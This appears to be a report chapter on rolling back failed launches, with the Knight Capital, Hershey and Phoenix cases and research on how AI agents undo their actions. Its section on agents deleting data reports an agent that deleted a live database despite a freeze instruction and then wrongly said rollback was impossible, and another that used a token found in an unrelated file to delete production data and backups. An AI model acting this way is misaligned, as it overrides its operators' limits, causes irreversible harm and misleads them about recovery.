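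Stopping the agent can also leave shelves empty, because shops keep selling. The coffee shelf from earlier has a safety stock of 30 packs and sells 20 a day, so if an order is due when the agent stops, that stock covers a delay of only a day and a half. A stop control therefore needs something to take over from the agent, such as a fixed reorder rule.

### Releasing in stages and running in parallel

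In a staged release, the new system handles a small share of the work at first, while the old one does the rest. If the agent starts with 5% of the orders, a failure loses £100 an hour instead of £2,000, and one that goes undetected for a week costs £16,800 before any cancellations.

This saving depends on how people discover the fault. Suppose nobody notices it until the agent has placed 20 wrong orders. At full speed that takes five hours, and the company can cancel all of them. At 5% of full speed it takes 100 hours, and the company can cancel only the orders from the last 24, so it loses £100 for each of the other 76 hours, or £7,600. A small release can make a fault harder to see, so the company should use it to check more closely. At 5% the agent places only 240 orders a day, which one person can read in four hours, and the first wrong one should turn up after about five hours on average.

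In parallel running, the old and new systems process the same work and staff compare the results. At first the new system only calculates, while the old one sends the orders. After the switch, the company can keep sending every sale and delivery to the old system so that it is ready to take over again. Birmingham's council did not run its old and new finance systems in parallel, so it had no such fallback.

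Parallel running suits payroll well, since two correct systems should pay each employee the same amount to the penny. It suits ordering less well, because two ordering systems can differ without either being wrong, and the trial can't show how suppliers would respond to orders that the new system never sends. A parallel run also finds faults only in the work that comes up during the trial, so one held in a quiet February reveals little about how the new system will handle a busy December.

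If ten planners each spend two hours a day comparing results for 40 working days, at £30 an hour, the trial costs £24,000. The trial is worth that cost if it has more than about a one in twelve chance of preventing the £288,000 loss.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a stop procedure

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software release. The account below comes from the US markets regulator, the SEC, in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), to which Knight consented without admitting or denying the findings.

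Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The firm was adding a function for a new New York Stock Exchange programme, which would be switched on by a marker on each order, called a flag. Knight reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally tracked how much of a customer's order had been filled and stopped sending smaller orders once it was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the tracking code and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the customer's order was filled.

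Knight began copying the new code to its eight servers in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the servers. Nobody checked, and no written procedure required a check. The staged rollout could not expose the mistake, because no real orders used the flag until the exchange's programme began on 1 August.

From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth began sending orders without stopping. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of small ones, resulting in 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of others that it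 did not own.

Senior staff at Knight saw a huge position building up in one account soon after the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty router, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

In one attempt, the technicians rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it worked. But incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too. The rollback had restored the old program but not the kind of orders it was built for. Disconnecting the router first would have stopped the losses, which averaged about $10 million a minute, and given the technicians time to discover this.

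Restoring the program could not undo Knight's trades either. Other firms had bought and sold the shares in good faith, and Knight realised its loss on the positions it was left with. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight also paid $12 million to settle the charges.

Knight had a less costly warning in October 2011, when it left test data in a live system after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders. A simple program that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have caught the August 2012 fault, whatever the cause.

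### Hershey: a launch just before Halloween

Knight could at least have disconnected its router immediately, but a chocolate maker can't stop shipping in September, because American retailers need sweets before Halloween.

In July 1999 Hershey switched to new software from three vendors for ordering, planning and dealing with customers. It had planned to switch in April, a quieter time, but the project ran late, so retailers were already placing their Halloween orders while staff were still learning the system. Hershey had chocolate in its warehouses but could not get all of it to the shops on time. Third-quarter sales fell about 12% from a year earlier and profit fell about 19%, and the company blamed much of the drop on the new system.

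The software became more reliable later, but Hershey could not recover the lost sales. A shop that has no Hershey bars in mid-October fills the shelf with another brand, and a delivery that arrives in November is worth little. Delaying the launch three months, from April to July, left Hershey weeks instead of months to find and correct faults before the peak. Waiting until after Christmas would have meant paying for the old systems for another half-year, but the first faults would have come in a much quieter period.

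### Phoenix: the staff left first

Canada's federal government gave up its experienced pay staff before it knew whether its new pay system worked. In 2009 it started to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). It also wanted to centralise pay work that nearly half of these bodies had done themselves. The aim was to process a payroll of about $22 billion a year more cheaply.

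The government cut about 1,200 pay adviser jobs in 46 departments and moved the work to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, with about 550 staff. The savings depended on Phoenix doing much of the work automatically. After the launch in 2016, Phoenix underpaid some employees, overpaid others and paid some nothing.

Canadian HR Reporter's *An ‘incomprehensible failure’* quotes the audit's finding that Phoenix could not perform some critical functions, such as processing requests for retroactive pay, and that the department knew about many of these weaknesses before the launch. Federal Retirees' *Auditor General Report on Phoenix Pay System an “incomprehensible failure”* (2018) reports that managers put the schedule and budget first and did not heed warnings from the Miramichi centre. They also cancelled a pilot in one department, which would have served as a staged release.

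Going back would have taken more than reinstalling the old program, because the advisers who knew each department's rules had retired or changed jobs. Keeping all 1,200 for another six months, at an assumed $70,000 a year each, would have cost $42 million. That is only about 0.2% of the yearly payroll, but 60% of the roughly $70 million a year the government expected the project to save, so a manager judged on those savings had a reason to let the advisers go on schedule.

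Ten years after launching Phoenix, the government is still trying to replace it. Phoenix had a backlog of more than 233,000 pay transactions on 30 September 2025, affecting at least 133,000 employees, according to the Global Payroll Association's *Phoenix backlog must be cleared to avoid old errors infecting new system* (2026). If the government does not clear the backlog before moving to the new system, Dayforce, the errors could carry over. All departments are due to be on Dayforce by March 2031, according to Lethbridge News Now's *Phoenix backlog needs to be cleared to avoid errors in new system* (2026).

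The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government's new pay system* (2026) concludes that the two responsible departments are managing the project in a way that can produce accurate and timely pay, and that they still have time to address the risks. One risk is that the government has been slow to simplify its pay rules. Canadian HR Reporter's *From Phoenix to Dayforce* explains that the government is customising Dayforce to fit those rules, although the auditor's lesson from Phoenix was to simplify the rules rather than customise the software. More custom code will mean more testing before each release.

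### When agents deleted the data

Two widely reported cases show what backups can do after an AI agent makes a mistake. Both involved programming agents rather than ordering agents, but the agents deleted live business data.

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a service for building software with AI, deleted data from a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, despite an instruction to freeze all changes. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway. According to The Stack, Replit's chief executive said that the company had backups and a one-click restore, and was now separating test databases from live ones automatically. An agent that has just made a mistake is a poor source on whether the mistake can be reversed. If Lemkin had believed this one, its claim could have done more lasting harm than the deletion.

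The second case was harder to reverse. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account of what happened on 24 April 2026. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor encountered a login problem in the company's test system and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway, the hosting company. Within nine seconds, the command had deleted the live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

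PocketOS restored its most recent usable backup, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Those records survived because the agent's command could not reach them. The payment system kept billing some newer clients that were missing from the restored database.

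Railway recovered the lost data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site and that the agent's command had made backups look unavailable. The recovery did not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms. PocketOS would also have had to merge the recovered database with any bookings entered since the deletion.

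Before the PocketOS case, Railway gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume on its website, but a deletion command sent by a program took effect immediately. A Railway employee had already acknowledged this in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum about a deletion on 13 April, telling another customer that such deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs.

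A token that PocketOS had created to manage web addresses could also delete the company's live database. Crane says that all of Railway's tokens had blanket powers, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but the website did not make the choice obvious.

A backup is safest with a different company from the one that runs the main system. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted an Australian investment fund's systems, including the copies it held in another region. The fund recovered because it had a backup outside Google Cloud (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra*, 2024). In May 2026 Google Cloud blocked Railway's account, which took Railway offline.

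### How well agents can undo their work

Researchers have only recently begun to measure recovery. *Always-On Agents*, a survey published in June 2026, found that 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory dealt with rollback, and that none measured how well recovery worked.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a company can always roll back what an agent knows, by cutting recent text from its context, but can only partly roll back what it did. If the agent's knowledge no longer matches what it did, the rollback creates a new error. Suppose an agent orders 200 packs of coffee at 10:00 and the company then restores it to its state at 9:55. The agent has no record of the order, so it orders another 200. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that several studies have shown this can happen unless the system records which actions have already taken effect outside it.

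The same thing can happen without a rollback if the supplier accepts an order but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this fault. The agents carried out tasks such as renewing a subscription or making a bank transfer in simulated business software, once normally and once with a lost confirmation. Two small models completed 83.5% of the tasks under normal conditions. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered correctly in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle.

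Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better. With a simple instruction to try again after an error, they recovered in 21% of cases, and 58% of all trials produced a duplicate, such as a second payment. On four tasks with several steps, Sah and colleagues also varied the moment of the fault:

| When the fault occurred | Recovery with simple retries | Recovery when a program checked before retrying |
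|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before confirmation | 43% | 75% |

Checking helped most when the change was already complete and the agent only needed to find that out. A half-finished change was much harder to handle, because seeing the problem did not give the agent a way to repair it. The 26% came entirely from one of the four tasks.

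The best remedy was to change the receiving systems rather than the agent. Each request can carry an idempotency key, a reference number that lets the receiving system detect a repeat and ignore it. Only some of the simulated services originally supported these keys, and recovery with keys was 33%. When the researchers made all 12 services support them, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. Twelve tasks are too few to predict the rate in a real company, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the model. A buyer can ask its suppliers whether they support such keys. It also has to issue a new key for each order it wants, even if two orders are identical. The test generated keys from the content of the request, so if a shop had wanted a second, identical delivery of coffee within the same task, the supplier's system would have ignored it.

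Undoing a completed change is a separate problem. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes snapshots of an agent's files and running programs, and puts a program between the agent and outside services. Before the agent changes a database, this program saves the old values. To roll back, the system restores those values in reverse order and then restores the files. It rejects any request that it can't compensate for. On 50 database tasks, the whole process added about 3% to the completion time.

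That takes few resources, but the prototype can undo changes only in databases. It also relies on nobody else changing the same data, which is rarely the case for a company's stock records. A purchase order also has effects outside the database, because the supplier starts to act on it.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set out three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly in *Can You Undo It?*. The company must have a full record of that state, it must be able to write the state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the change. An unsent draft order can meet all three. Once the supplier has the order, the third condition is no longer met, and the company can only compensate for the change.

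Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools that AI agents use into five classes of reversibility. They put 333 in the lowest class, which covers actions such as reading data. Of the other 203, they put 115 in the least reversible class and only 31 in the class that allows exact restoration. These ratings are drafts made with AI help. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI suggestions, and agreed with only half, moving most of the rest to a less reversible class. The exact shares are uncertain, but a company shouldn't assume that a tool has an undo function.

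Their experiments also show that restoring an earlier copy exactly can erase later work. When a colleague added a paragraph to a file that an agent had edited, restoring the earlier copy removed both changes. A method that compared the versions kept the paragraph, but left the decision to a person if the agent and the colleague had changed the same lines. Similarly, a company that finds an error on Thursday and restores Monday's database loses three days of records of real deliveries and sales, so its stock record is wrong again. If only a few entries are false, correcting them one by one is safer.

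### What to prepare before launch

A company has to set up most of these safeguards before a failure. To be able to restore an earlier version of a program, it has to save more than the old code. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists the old settings, the versions of connected tools, the switches (flags) that turn functions on, and the steps for converting data back. Knight had no plan that covered its flag. A company that rents its model also needs the vendor to keep the old version available.

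To plan for restoring its data, the company has to decide how many hours of records it can tolerate losing and how long it can work without the system. The first limit sets how often to make backups, and the second sets how fast it must be able to restore them. The company can only know whether it can meet these limits by practising a restore on a spare machine. At least one backup should be out of reach of every login the agent could find.

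For commitments, the company needs a list of open orders with their cancellation deadlines, and checkpoints before actions that nobody can reverse. It could also try to pay suppliers to extend free cancellation from 24 to 72 hours, which would save 48 × £2,000 = £96,000 in a failure that lasts a week. But the agent places about 1.75 million orders a year, so a charge of 10p an order would come to £175,000 a year. Finding the fault after two days instead of seven would save £240,000, so the money is probably better spent on monitoring.

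The staff can't simply take over the agent's work, because 4,800 orders a day at five minutes each would take 400 hours, or 50 people working eight-hour shifts. A realistic fallback is a fixed reorder rule for most products, with planners handling the exceptions. The planners need practice, which Starbucks' staff already had when they returned to manual counts. If ten planners spend one eight-hour day every three months ordering without the agent, the practice costs £9,600 a year at £30 an hour.

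Somebody also needs the authority to stop the agent at any hour, and a clear rule for when to do it, such as stopping if daily spending is twice the normal level and investigating afterwards. If the person on duty on Friday evening has to wait 60 hours for a manager, the agent places another £120,000 of mistaken orders, and by Monday the company can cancel only the last £48,000 of them for free.

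A company loses the ability to roll back as old records go out of date, licences end and people leave. It should therefore keep the old system until the new one has got through a peak season and a year-end and staff have completed a practice rollback, rather than retire it on a date set in the budget. If the old system costs £10,000 a month, keeping it for six more months costs £60,000, which is worthwhile if the chance of needing it to avoid a £288,000 loss is more than about one in five.
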